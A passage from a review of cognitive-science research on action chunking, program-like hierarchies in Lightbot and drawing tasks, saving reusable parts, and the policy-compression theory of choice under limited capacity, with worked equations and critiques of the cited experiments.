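*Repetition costs in sequence chunking (2023)* reports that long sequences are harder to repeat than to switch to, although a chunk that a person has just performed should be easier to perform again. When people worked from memory, repeating a sequence led to more errors than switching did, and it slowed the start of long sequences relative to short ones. The proposed explanation is that people who repeat a long sequence plan more of it in advance and have to resolve conflicts between its chunks. After a switch, they may put off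 planning the later chunks until they reach them. Start times therefore depend on when people plan as well as on what they have stored.

Éltető and colleagues report that learning a new sequence did not erase people's knowledge of the old one. The fixed cycle changed in the ninth week. When the old cycle returned a week later, people still responded 21 ms faster to its common runs than to rare ones, compared with 33 ms before the change. They then kept their knowledge of both cycles as the two alternated. The model could not reproduce this because it forgot one cycle as it learned the other.

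### Habits and limited attention to the world

Habits may also produce fixed runs. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, described earlier, each step of a habitual sequence leads to the next. The steps become linked if the person repeats the sequence often enough, even if they have not found a short description of it and gain nothing from the order of its steps. A habitual sequence should also be hard to interrupt, so a person may continue it after the situation has changed.

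Recent computer models produce similar behavior by restricting what an artificial neural network can perceive. In *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding*, a network must compress detailed sensory information to fit through a narrow channel. It develops stable internal activity that tracks time, then learns to produce runs of actions where its surroundings are predictable. Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues, in *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum*, base a similar model on two connected parts of the brain. In this model, the cortex sends simple, noisy signals to the striatum, a deeper region involved in habits, and the striatum supplies the detailed timing. After training by reward, the model produces chunks and slips, in which it takes the wrong action.

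These models, like theories that derive chunks from low policy complexity, compress information about the state of the world, so they may not shorten the list of actions. The simulations show that limited channel capacity can be enough to produce chunks, but people could form the same chunks to respond faster or to remember a sequence.

### Chunk boundaries and goals

Most of the chunks in these experiments did not end at something the person wanted. Wu and colleagues paid people for speed and accuracy over many key presses, so someone who had stored ABC as a chunk got no separate reward for reaching C. The listeners in Planton and colleagues' experiments also had no reason to want a pair of Bs. An observer who treated the end of every chunk as a subgoal would therefore infer goals that people did not have.

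The observer could also miss real goals. Ramkumar and colleagues' monkeys received a drop of food each time they returned to the center, which they did on every second movement. Any chunk of three or more movements therefore included at least one rewarded return to the center without a boundary there.

A pause may show where a person chooses what to do next. A cook might pause because the water has boiled and that part of the task is finished, or because they can only remember or plan a few steps at a time. The length of the pause won't distinguish these cases, but changing the situation partway through the chunk might. If the water is already hot and the cook still fills the kettle and switches it on, they probably did those steps out of habit.

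## Experiments in which people write out their own hierarchy

A pause before a key press may mean that a person is starting a chunk, making an awkward movement or reacting to a surprise. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people to write their plans as computer programs. A program shows which actions the writer grouped together and where they reused each group. In a 2025 study, Correa and colleagues collected such programs using Lightbot, a game in which players write programs to guide a robot around a grid and switch on lights.

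### Writing programs for a robot

Participants built their programs by dragging instructions into boxes on a screen. They could use five actions (walk, jump, turn left, turn right and activate light) and up to four subroutines. A subroutine could contain actions and calls to other subroutines or to itself. Participants could watch the robot run a program before deciding whether to change it.

Each person had ten problems to solve. The shortest program for a problem earned a bonus of 40 cents, and longer programs earned less. An on-screen counter showed the number of instructions. The tutorial explained that subroutines can make a program longer as well as shorter, and did not tell people to reuse them. The boxes were empty at the start of each problem, so nobody could carry a subroutine over to the next one. Of the 193 people who finished, Correa and colleagues analyzed 171, leaving out those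 who had taken more than three college programming courses. These 171 people wrote 1,668 programs.

In the problem described earlier, calling one subroutine three times shortens the program from 18 instructions to 13. Another 13-instruction program calls its subroutine only twice and gets the robot to the lights in fewer steps, but participants wrote it less often.

### Four accounts of the programs people write

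Correa and colleagues compared four accounts of how people choose among the programs that solve a problem:

- *Random choice* makes every working program equally probable.
- *Fewest steps* makes a program's probability proportional to e^(−β × steps), where the steps are the actions the robot carries out.
- *MDL* makes it proportional to e^(−β × instructions), where the instructions are those the person wrote.
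- *Grammar induction* makes a program more probable if it calls the same subroutines repeatedly.

The researchers fitted β to the data. For MDL the best-fitting value was 0.98, so each extra instruction makes a program about 2.7 times less probable.

Grammar induction describes a random process that writes a program one instruction at a time. Each instruction is either a call to a subroutine, with a fixed probability, or one of the five actions, which are all equally likely. If it is a call, the process either picks an existing subroutine *k* or creates a new one:

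P(existing subroutine k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new subroutine) = α / (n + α)

Here *n* is the number of calls so far, *n_k* is the number of those to subroutine *k*, and α sets how readily the process creates new subroutines. Suppose α = 1 and the program has called subroutine A three times and subroutine B once. The next call goes to A with probability 3/5, to B with probability 1/5, and to a new subroutine with probability 1/5.

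Each call to a subroutine therefore makes another call to it more likely. With α = 1, the probability that four calls in a row all go to one subroutine is 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of two calls to one subroutine and then two to another is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24. Two programs can differ in this way and still have the same length, which makes them equally good under MDL. The *reuse bias* is a preference for calling an existing subroutine again beyond what the saving in length explains.

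### Which account fits best

The researchers scored each model by its BIC (Bayesian information criterion), which measures how badly the model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better.

| Account | BIC |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 |
| MDL | 33,582 |
| Fewest steps | 31,769 |
| MDL and fewest steps | 30,549 |
| Grammar induction | 26,987 |
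| Grammar induction and fewest steps | 25,680 |

The penalty is only about 7 points per parameter, so it hardly affects the ranking. Grammar induction gives a typical program written by a person about seven times the probability that MDL does. A version of grammar induction also fit best on each of the ten problems separately.

Fewest steps did better than MDL, which is surprising because the bonus depended only on the length of the program. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may have found a short route first and then compressed it. In one problem, these aims conflicted. Many participants wrote a subroutine for "turn left, jump, activate light" and called it three times, then used four separate actions for the last light: walk, turn right, jump, activate light. Writing "turn right, walk" and calling the subroutine a fourth time would have saved an instruction but added a step. Nobody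 did this, although both MDL and grammar induction favor it.

### Same actions, different programs

Some pairs of programs make the robot behave identically, so an observer who saw only the robot could not tell them apart. In one problem, the common program called a single subroutine three times, with a left turn before two of the calls. Fewer people put the left turn and the call into a second subroutine, although the program would have been the same length. Fewer people also moved the left turn into the original subroutine, which they could then have called in only two places.

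In another problem, the common program was longer than a rare one that produced the same actions. The common program called one short subroutine many times, while the rare one had more subroutines and called each less often. This can happen in the left-turn example if a left turn comes before three out of four calls. A second subroutine then adds two instructions and removes three, which makes the program one instruction shorter. A participant who leaves it out gets a smaller bonus.

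People may have avoided programs with extra subroutines because they dislike defining another one, rather than because they particularly wanted to reuse the ones they had. But that would not explain why few people moved the left turn into the original subroutine, since that program still has only one subroutine.

The two 13-instruction programs are weaker evidence for the reuse bias than they appear. The common program has a third call where the rare one has another action. Correa and colleagues calculate that grammar induction makes the common program 3.32 times as probable as the rare one, using α = 1 and a probability of 1/2 that an instruction is a call. With those values, the third call has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and any particular action has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. But with the values that best fit all the programs, α = 4.23 and a call probability of 0.12, the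 third call has a probability of about 4% and any particular action about 18%. Grammar induction then favors the rare program.

Grammar induction's better fit may come partly from features other than its reuse rule. Unlike MDL, it can give a call a lower probability than an action, and it has a separate parameter for creating subroutines. None of the six models kept separate probabilities for calls and actions while dropping the reuse rule, so the BIC scores don't show how much the reuse rule contributes.

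The conclusion that people depart from MDL also depends on the code. Correa and colleagues count every instruction as one unit, however often the program uses it. In a code that gives shorter names to more probable instructions, repeated calls to the same subroutine take fewer bits. With α = 1, specifying four calls to one subroutine takes 2 bits, while specifying two calls each to two subroutines takes 4.6. The programs are evidence that people do not simply minimize the number of instructions, but people could still be minimizing description length in a code like this one.

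### Variety and ease

People wrote many different programs. Depending on the problem, 5% to 35% of participants wrote the most common program, and one problem had 125 different solutions. People who wrote common programs finished faster and ran fewer tests, even after controlling for the number of instructions and steps. According to the fitted relationship, a program that 50 people wrote took about a third less time to finish than one that a single person wrote.

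Correa and colleagues conclude that people prefer hierarchies that are easier to reason about. A program that keeps calling the same subroutine may be easier to run in one's head, and relying on a few favorite subroutines leaves fewer options to consider at each point. But the common programs may just be the ones people think of first, which would also make them quick to write.

### Changes to the programs and the effect of the interface

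A full comparison would need the probability of every possible program, but there are 3.8 trillion sequences of 18 actions alone. Correa and colleagues instead had a computer find at least 1,000 of the shortest routes for each problem and rewrite each route with different subroutines. Only 41% of participants' programs matched one of the resulting programs, so the researchers altered 868 of the participants' 1,668 programs (52%) before the main analysis, which raised the share to 78%.

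The most frequent change, which affected 28% of programs, was to remove subroutines called only once and put their instructions where the call had been. In 13% of programs, the researchers replaced actions that a participant had written out in full with a call to one of the participant's existing subroutines. The second change added reuse that participants had not written, which could favor grammar induction.

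Correa and colleagues repeated the analysis on the unaltered programs. Grammar induction with fewest steps still fit best, with a BIC of 29,840 compared with 33,043 for MDL with fewest steps. However, the best value of α rose from about 2.5 to 45. At that value, the formula for calls makes two calls each to two subroutines about 7.6 times as probable as four calls to one. Calling a subroutine still makes the next call to it more likely, but new subroutines become much more probable. They think the subroutines that people called only once may explain the increase in α.

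Each of those subroutines makes its program one instruction longer and is never reused, so neither MDL nor the reuse bias gives a reason to write it. The person may have been marking off a part of the task that made sense to them, or may have planned to call the subroutine again but found no further use for it.

The interface may also have encouraged reuse, as Correa and colleagues acknowledge, because participants saw boxes for subroutines on every problem and may have felt they were supposed to fill them. The finished programs also don't show how people arrived at them. Someone could plan the whole route step by step and look for repetitions afterward, or think of the subroutine first and build the route around it. And because the robot carried out the actions, the experiment does not show whether people would organize their own movements the same way.

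### Reused sequences in planning

If people favor subroutines they have used before, chance differences in their early choices could lead them to develop different habits. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) found something like this in people who planned their own moves. According to Correa and colleagues, the 2015 analysis used a model similar to grammar induction.

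Participants moved between six locations, winning or losing points with each move. Most moves changed the score slightly, but three lost 70 points and one won 140. They started at a random location and had to plan three to five moves.

Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, describe three shortcuts participants used. They tended to ignore whatever came after a large loss. They divided their routes into parts, most of which ended with the 140-point move. They also remembered and reused earlier parts instead of working out the same moves again. Different people reused different parts, depending on their early experience with the task.

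These shortcuts sometimes lowered participants' scores. From one location, the best sequence of five moves included the 140-point move twice and lost 210 points on the other moves, for a total of 70. Participants most often chose the second-best sequence, worth 60 points. The best sequence started with a large loss, so someone who stopped planning at that point would not discover that it was worth taking.

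Compression here means planning with less computation. Huys and colleagues report that people's subgoals reduced the computation needed to evaluate their choices by nearly as much as possible. Remembering a sequence also reduces computation, because the person doesn't have to search for it again. But the researchers inferred the parts by fitting models to people's choices, so the evidence for the hierarchy is less direct than a written program would be. The 140-point move also gave everyone an obvious place to end a part, and Daniel and colleagues question whether people would divide the task as efficiently without it.

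### Learning how to draw

The order in which people draw strokes gives clues to how they group the parts of a drawing. In *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction*, Tian, Kryven and colleagues (2020) recruited 104 people to copy the letters of an invented alien alphabet on touchscreens, and excluded two of them. Every letter had two to four vertical lines and some smaller shapes. One group practiced on letters whose smaller shapes were grouped vertically along the lines, while the other practiced on letters with horizontal objects, such as dumbbells. Both groups then copied the same 18 ambiguous figures.

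Some people in the first group drew a vertical line, added everything that belonged on it, and then moved on to the next line. Nobody in the second group did this. In the other common strategies, people drew all the vertical lines first and then added the smaller shapes.

To test whether people had learned how the parts fit together or had only picked up a habit of moving the hand up and down, Tian and colleagues rotated the final figures for a new set of participants. Those who had practiced on vertical groups now tended to move horizontally between strokes. Their grouping of the parts had turned with the figures, which a habit of moving in one direction can't explain.

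The researchers then built a model that learns a library L of drawing subroutines from the practice figures. It looks for the library with the highest value of

P(L) × P(figures | L)

The first term favors a library with a short description, and the second favors one that allows short programs for the figures. This is the same trade-off as in L(H) + L(D | H), with probabilities in place of code lengths. The model also assigns each possible order of strokes a movement cost, based on people's tendencies to start at the top left, keep movements short and work in particular directions.

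The model learned to draw skewers from the first set of practice figures and horizontal barbells from the second. On the shared figures, each version of the model had stroke orders closer to those of people who had practiced on the same set. The full model also predicted people's strokes better than its program learning or its movement costs alone, but people with the same practice resembled each other more than they resembled the model.

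Movement effort alone does not explain how people draw. The evidence that people look for short descriptions is weaker, because the version of the model without program learning had no subroutines. Tian and colleagues did not compare the model with one that learns subroutines but has no preference for short descriptions.

### Saving parts for future tasks

Participants in Lightbot lost their subroutines at the end of each problem. In everyday life people can keep routines, but they must choose which to keep before they know what they will need. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people base this choice on the tasks they have already solved or on the ones they expect.

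Participants reproduced patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining six basic shapes. They could, for example, add one shape to another, subtract one from another, or reflect a shape. At any point they could save what they had built as a *helper* and use it in later patterns.

The researchers measure how much a set of helpers H shortens a set of programs P by its *compression utility*:

CU(H, P) = Σ |h| × occ(h, P)

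The sum runs over the helpers, where |h| is the size of helper *h* and occ(h, P) is the number of programs that contain it, not counting places where it is already part of another helper. The formula omits the space needed to store the helpers, which a full description length would include.

*Retrospective compression* chooses the helpers with the highest CU for the programs written so far. *Prospective compression* chooses those with the highest expected value,

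E[CU(H, P*)]

where P* contains the programs for all the tasks, past and future. The expectation depends on what the person thinks is coming, given the tasks so far.

Suppose someone has just built a pattern of size 10 that contains a diagonal cross of size 4. If only past use counts, saving the whole pattern is better, because it scores 10 and the cross scores 4. But if the person expects to need the cross in three more patterns and never to reuse the whole pattern, the cross scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the whole pattern still scores 10.

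The researchers recruited 30 people for each of two experiments. In Experiment 1, most of the 14 patterns were modifications of earlier ones, so finished patterns were useful to save. Experiment 2 had 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden part, which was more useful to save than any finished pattern. The researchers combined this part with a basic shape in four ways: adding the shape, subtracting it, keeping only the overlap, and adding the shape to the part's inverse.

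| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns completed correctly | 92% | 82% |
| Average steps people took | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Average steps using only basic shapes | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Compression from people's helpers | close to the best possible | close to the best possible |
| Compression from retrospective helpers | close to the best possible | lower than people's |

The "best possible" helpers are those the researchers could choose knowing all the patterns. In Experiment 1, the results fit both kinds of compression. In Experiment 2, people saved helpers that were more useful over the whole series than those the retrospective method chose. People also did better in both experiments than the language model GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to represent a general preference for certain kinds of shapes. Three simpler models could not complete both series, so the comparison excludes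 them.

These results count against one method of retrospective compression, but Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a full model of prospective compression to compare with people's choices. Such a model would have to predict which patterns are likely to come next and choose helpers accordingly. Without one, it is hard to rule out that people saved parts that looked simple or versatile, without predicting later patterns. The comparison with GPT-5.2 only partly addresses this, because the language model received the patterns as rows of zeros and ones and may not pick out the same shapes that people do.

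The comparison may also make individual participants look better than they were, because the researchers pooled everyone's helpers and kept the most common ones, which filters out individual mistakes. The samples were also small. The main results list 30 people per experiment, but according to an appendix, only 26 and 25 remained after exclusions.

A person also doesn't need foresight to save a part that has already appeared in two patterns, since saving it would have shortened the work they have just done. The first pattern in a new group is a better test of foresight, because the hidden part has appeared only once and the whole pattern, being larger, has the higher retrospective score. Someone who has worked out how the groups are built should still save the part.

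## Experiments on choice with limited capacity

People can also simplify their behavior by taking less account of the situation they are in. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) give the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment that works reasonably well for most patients. Tailoring the treatment to each patient would bring better results, but the doctor would have more to find out and remember. According to the theory of *policy compression*, people give up some reward to reduce policy complexity, the number of bits of information their choice of action carries about the situation, or state.

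### The best policy under a capacity limit

Let P(s) be how often state s occurs, π(a | s) the probability that the person chooses action a there, and P(a) how often they choose a overall. Policy complexity is

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / P(a)]

where the first sum runs over the states and the second over the actions. If the person acts the same way in every state, π(a | s) equals P(a), so the logarithm is always zero. If four equally common states each have their own action, the ratio is always 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, and the complexity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

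Now let Q(s, a) be the average reward for choosing a in state s, and let V be the person's average reward over all states. A person with limited capacity wants the largest V they can get without I(S; A) going over the limit. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price, and look for the policy that maximizes

βV − I(S; A)

where β sets how much information a unit of reward is worth.

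Suppose the person becomes slightly more likely to choose a in state s. For each visit to that state, this adds βQ(s, a) to the total and subtracts log [π(a | s) / P(a)]. (The derivative has two other terms, but they cancel, because choosing a more often in one state also makes it more common overall.) Under the best policy, the person can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The difference between the two amounts must therefore be the same for every action they use in that state, which means that

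π(a | s) = P(a) × e^(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The factor P(a) favors actions that the person often chooses elsewhere, and e^(βQ) favors actions that pay well in this state. When β is small, people do nearly the same thing everywhere. When β is large, they nearly always choose the best action for the state.

P(a) also depends on the policy, so a computer has to find the two together. Starting from an initial value of P(a), it calculates the policy, recalculates P(a) from that policy, and repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) credit the framework to the information theorist Naftali Tishby and his collaborators.

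### An example with three states

Suppose three states are equally common. Action A is right in states 1 and 2, and action B is right in state 3. The right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A 86.1% of the time overall and B 13.9%. To check this, multiply the frequency of the right action by e, or about 2.718:

- In states 1 and 2, A gets 0.861 × 2.718 = 2.340 and B gets 0.139, so the person chooses A 94.4% of the time.
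- In state 3, A gets 0.861 and B gets 0.139 × 2.718 = 0.379, so the person chooses A 69.4% of the time.

The average of 94.4%, 94.4% and 69.4% is 86.1%, as it should be. The person chooses A more than two-thirds of the time in a state where A never pays, so someone who watched only that state would probably conclude that the person preferred A.

| β | A chosen overall | A chosen in state 3 | Average reward | Policy complexity (bits) |
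|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 86% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 72% | 26% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 67% | 4% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Infinite | 67% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The curve of reward against complexity rises steeply and then levels off. The first 0.39 bits raise the average reward by 0.21, while the remaining 0.53 bits add only 0.12. The slope at each point is 1/β when complexity is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). No policy can be above the curve, but many are below it. For example, a person who chooses between A and B by tossing a coin has a policy complexity of zero and an average reward of 0.5, although always choosing A would earn 0.67 with the same complexity.

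Most models of learning from reward use a similar rule without the factor P(a). The two rules differ most in the mistakes they predict. Suppose there is also an action C, which is never right. With β = 1, the ordinary rule predicts that in state 3 people will choose B 58% of the time, and A and C 21% each. Policy compression predicts that they will never choose C, so all their mistakes in state 3 will be A.

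### Preferring common actions

People tend to repeat their past actions regardless of the reward, which psychologists call *perseveration*. The factor P(a) could explain this tendency, and a 2020 analysis tested that explanation on two existing datasets. In one, 91 people learned which of three keys was right for each of three or six pictures. In the other, 1,000 people played an online game in which they reported either which way leaves were pointing or which way the leaves were moving.

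People earned close to the maximum reward possible at their level of policy complexity, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.96 between actual and maximum reward. But matching responses to the pictures raises both complexity and reward, so a strong correlation would be likely even if people were not trading one off against the other. A more specific test estimated the weight on log P(a), which the theory predicts to be exactly 1. The estimates were between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the people in one data set and 96% in the other. However, the analysis estimated P(a) from only the last five trials, so the weight could partly reflect a habit of repeating recent responses rather than a preference for responses that are common in the whole task.

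Lai and Gershman designed three new tasks to separate policy compression from ordinary learning, and ran them online with 200 people. In each task, people saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press. Each task compared two conditions:

1. All three images appeared equally often, or one appeared 60% of the time and the others 20% each. For each rare image, the two wrong keys paid off equally often, but one of them was the right key for the common image.
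2. Each image had its own right key, or one key was right for all three images. In the condition with the shared key, two of the images also had a second key that always paid.
3. People had two seconds to respond, or only one. Two of the three images shared a right key in both conditions.

In all three tasks, people favored the common key where the theory predicts. The numbers in the table are effect sizes, the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people.

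| Condition | Policy complexity | Reward | Preference for the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image more frequent | no reliable change | higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rare images |
| One key right for all images | lower (0.20) | higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 for the images with two right keys |
| One second to respond | lower (0.50) | lower (0.49) | 0.32 for the image with a different right key |

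The higher reward in the first task is weaker evidence than the preference, because people also had three times as much practice with the frequent image. In the second task, choosing the shared key over another key that always gave a reward did not change how much reward people received. In the third, people pressed the common key by mistake more often under time pressure, while mistakes not predicted by the theory to increase showed no reliable change.

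These effects are small to moderate, and they don't require people to know how often they use each key across the whole task. A common key is more likely to be the one a person has just pressed, so people who sometimes repeat their last response would show a similar preference. Lai and Gershman did not include this tendency in the alternative models they tested, and they acknowledge that other kinds of perseveration may have contributed.

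### How the cost grows

More complex policies may also take longer to carry out. Suppose a person stores each response as a string of binary digits and reads the digits one by one until they know what to do. A policy that depends more on the state needs longer strings on average, so response time should increase linearly with policy complexity. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

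If more complex policies take longer to use, the best level of complexity depends on how long people have to wait between choices. Suppose a simple policy earns 0.5 per choice and takes half a second, while a complex one earns 0.75 and takes a full second. Without a wait, the simple policy earns 1.0 per second and the complex one 0.75. With a two-second wait after each choice, the simple policy earns 0.2 per second and the complex one 0.25, so the complex policy is better.

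Liu and colleagues used this reasoning to look for a mental cost on top of the cost in time. In their theory, people choose the level of complexity I that maximizes

[V(I) − cost(I)] / [response time(I) + waiting time]

The researchers compared three versions of the cost: zero, a straight line (θ₁I), and a curve that gets steeper (θ₁I + θ₂I²). The data came from four experiments in which people pressed keys in response to images. In the first three, people worked for three minutes at a time, so responding faster let them make more choices. In the fourth, every trial lasted 1.5 seconds however fast they responded.

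| What varied | People | No cost | Straight line | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| 2, 4 or 6 images | 99 | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| 2, 6 or 7 images | 153 | −862 | −256 | −222 |
| Larger reward of 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 119 | −520 | −276 | −149 |

The scores measure how well each version predicts data left out of the fitting, and higher is better. People used more complex policies when the wait was longer, when there were more images and when the reward was larger. But their policies were less complex than the ones that would have earned them the most, which is why the version without a mental penalty for complexity did so badly. The version whose penalty steepens as complexity rises fit best in every experiment. If the penalty depended only on I², going from 0.5 bits to 1 bit would add three times as much to it as going from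 0 to 0.5.

A penalty of this kind could look like a fixed limit on memory, because each extra bit would add a larger penalty than the last until people stopped finding it worthwhile. Liu and colleagues note that they found no such limit, since policy complexity still rose when the number of images increased from six to seven.

The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is less secure. Liu and colleagues preregistered their tests of how people's behavior would change, but added the comparison of cost functions afterward. They also assumed that people always use the best policy for their chosen level of complexity. The steepening curve had its largest advantage in the fourth experiment. The total reward in that experiment's low-paying condition was so small that the theory predicted people would ignore the images, but they did not. Liu and colleagues therefore made a further assumption,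 that a correct response in that condition was worth 75% as much to people as one in the high-paying condition.

### Choosing among many actions

In everyday life there are usually far too many available actions to consider, and people think of only a few before deciding. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) adds this restriction to the theory, which has so far assumed that people consider every action. In the extended theory, a person first settles on a limited set of actions and then uses the best policy they can within it.

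They tested the idea with six images and seven keys. Six of the keys each matched a different image, and pressing one earned 1 point if its image was showing and lost 0.18 points otherwise. The seventh was a safe key that always earned 0.2 points. People did the task with deadlines of 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds, and lost a point whenever they missed one. The analysis included 75 people and excluded 26 others who missed 20 or more deadlines.

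Leaving out keys can substantially reduce earnings. Someone who learns the right key for three of the images and presses the safe key for the rest earns 0.6 points per trial on average, with a policy complexity of 1.79 bits. With the same policy complexity, someone who uses all six keys other than the safe one could press the right key 88% of the time and earn about 0.86 points. But they would need to learn what six keys do, and the theory doesn't account for the effort of learning.

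With longer deadlines, people used more complex policies and more keys, pressed the safe key less often and earned more. Each additional bit of policy complexity was associated with about 0.27 seconds of extra response time. People who used more keys tended to have more complex policies, with a correlation of 0.67. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a person who uses only two keys can't have a policy complexity above 1 bit. But Liu and Gershman found that complexity was not spread evenly over the range allowed by two, three, six or seven keys, so the upper limit alone does not explain the correlation.

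The keys people pressed only roughly indicate which keys they considered, because someone may consider a key and never choose it, or press one by accident.

The theory also suggests why people tend to think first of actions that are good in general, even when they are poor choices for the current situation. Liu and Gershman simulated a task with 16 states and 32 actions. When the simulated person considered only a few actions and had low policy complexity, drawing mostly from actions with high average reward worked better than drawing at random. This held only if the person then made the best use of the actions drawn. A method that corrected for drawing some actions more often than others removed the advantage.

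### Chunks that let people stop looking

In its basic form, policy compression reduces complexity by making people less responsive to the state, which usually lowers their reward. Chunks can reduce complexity without this loss if states follow a predictable order. In the doctoral thesis *Policy compression*, Lai (2024) accounts for chunks by measuring how much information the state adds to what a person already knows from other sources, such as their last action.

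Suppose four images appear equally often, and each has its own key, labeled A, B, C or D. If the order is random, pressing the right key every time takes 2 bits of information per press. Now suppose the images always come in the pairs AB and CD, and each pair is equally likely to come next. After pressing A, a person can press B without looking at the image. They need to look only at the start of each pair, where 1 bit is enough to choose between A and C. The average drops to 0.5 bits per press with no loss of accuracy.

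AB has become a chunk because the person can choose the next action from the last one. The person can therefore attend less to the images, as in *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding*.

Lai tested these predictions and reports that people use chunks to reduce cognitive load when events follow a predictable order. The theory assumes that knowing the last action takes no capacity, but people have to remember it and keep track of their place in the chunk. People might also form these chunks for speed or out of habit, as in the experiments on practiced key presses. Changing an image halfway through a chunk could show whether people had stopped looking, but people acting out of habit would also press the old key. A test of the theory would therefore also have to show that people form such chunks more readily when their capacity is under greater strain.

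Lai suggests that habits and policy compression may be closely connected in the brain. Based on studies of brain damage and the learning of movement sequences, Lai proposes that one part of the striatum learns a default policy from past actions. In this proposal, a neighboring part learns which actions bring the most reward, but departing from the default carries a penalty.

### People who fall short of the curve

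Many people's results fall below the curve of reward against complexity, which means they don't make the best use of their limited capacity. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, measured this gap in data from 36 healthy people and 49 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Participants learned which of three keys was right for each of two to six images.

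The patients had less complex policies on average and fell further below the curve. But patients and healthy people whose policies were equally complex earned about the same reward, so the difference in averages need not mean that the groups made the trade-off differently. In both groups, people with less complex policies tended to fall further below the curve, with correlations of about −0.6 between complexity and the size of the gap.

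Gershman and Lai attribute the gap to imperfect learning. The best policy requires knowing the reward for every action in every state, which the participants had to learn. In a simulation, learners who subtracted a penalty for complexity from their rewards also ended up below the curve, especially if they updated their policies too quickly. But the simulated learners learned more slowly than people, and their gap did not grow with the number of images as people's did.

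Liu and Gershman found a more extreme case in their task with seven keys. Thirteen people earned 0.15 points or less per trial, although they could have earned 0.2 by pressing the safe key every time. Most of this group's results combined low policy complexity with the use of six or seven keys, so considering too few keys can't explain their low scores. Liu and Gershman think these people may have misjudged how many points each key gave, and simulations with inaccurate values produced similar results.

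These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. A person who falls below the curve could have learned poorly, overlooked some actions or never tried to trade reward against complexity. Their reward and complexity alone are not enough to tell which.

The studies also disagree about whether people have a fixed capacity. Gershman and Lai found that policy complexity stayed roughly constant as the number of images grew, while Liu and colleagues found that it increased. People also used more bits when rewards were larger, so the amount they use probably reflects effort as well as ability.

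### Working memory and habits

A different explanation is that people remember what they have just learned, and fall back on habits when there is too much to remember. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this explanation on seven data sets with a total of 594 people. In six of the data sets, each image had one right key and two wrong ones. Blocks had two to six images, so some strained working memory much more than others.

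Collins looked at which mistakes people made. If people learn from their mistakes, they should prefer the wrong key they have tried less often. They did so when there were few images, but this preference disappeared with six images in four of the five data sets that included six-image blocks. In two data sets, people's later mistakes with large sets of images were more often repeats than new ones.

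Models that combine working memory with ordinary learning from reward predicted that people would keep avoiding their past mistakes. Adding policy compression did not correct this prediction. The best model combined working memory with a slow habit process that strengthens the link between an image and a key whenever a person presses that key, even if the key is wrong. This process alone would never learn which key is right, but working memory leads people to press the right key often enough for the habit to become useful. A similar combination also fit best in the seventh data set, where the right key was not always rewarded.

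This is strong evidence that policy compression does not explain all of people's mistakes in these tasks. It is less clear that habits can replace it as an explanation. In Collins's model, a habit links a key to one image, whereas Lai and Gershman's participants favored keys that were right for other images. However, Collins's models also include a general tendency to repeat actions across consecutive trials, which might account for that preference.

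Lai and Gershman found that policy compression did better than an earlier model that combined working memory and learning from reward. The earlier model did not predict the preference for common keys or the effect of time pressure on people's choices, and it wrongly predicted that people with more complex policies would respond faster. But it had no habit process like the one Collins later proposed. Habits could also produce an effect of time pressure if people had too little time to consult their memory.

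Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, combined neural networks with simpler models of learning to find out what a model needs to predict people's choices. The successful models kept flexible memories of past events, rather than just adjusting a single estimate of each action's value. This counts against simple accounts of how people learn a policy, but it does not show whether the resulting policy is a compromise between reward and complexity.

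### Uncertainty that costs nothing

In the earlier example, the cook who always adds salt and the cook who tosses a coin both have a policy complexity of zero. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework* that the coin-tosser's policy should count as more demanding because it involves keeping more than one action in mind.

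The formula for policy complexity can also be written as

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty irreducible, although learning may reduce it over time. They propose that it has a cost of its own:

cost = I(S; A) + ηH(A | S)

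Here η is at least 0 and less than 1, and setting it to 0 gives the original theory. If η = 0.5, the coin-tosser's policy requires half a bit, while always adding salt still requires none.

The best policy then becomes

π(a | s) ∝ [P(a) × e^(βQ(s, a))]^(1/(1 − η))

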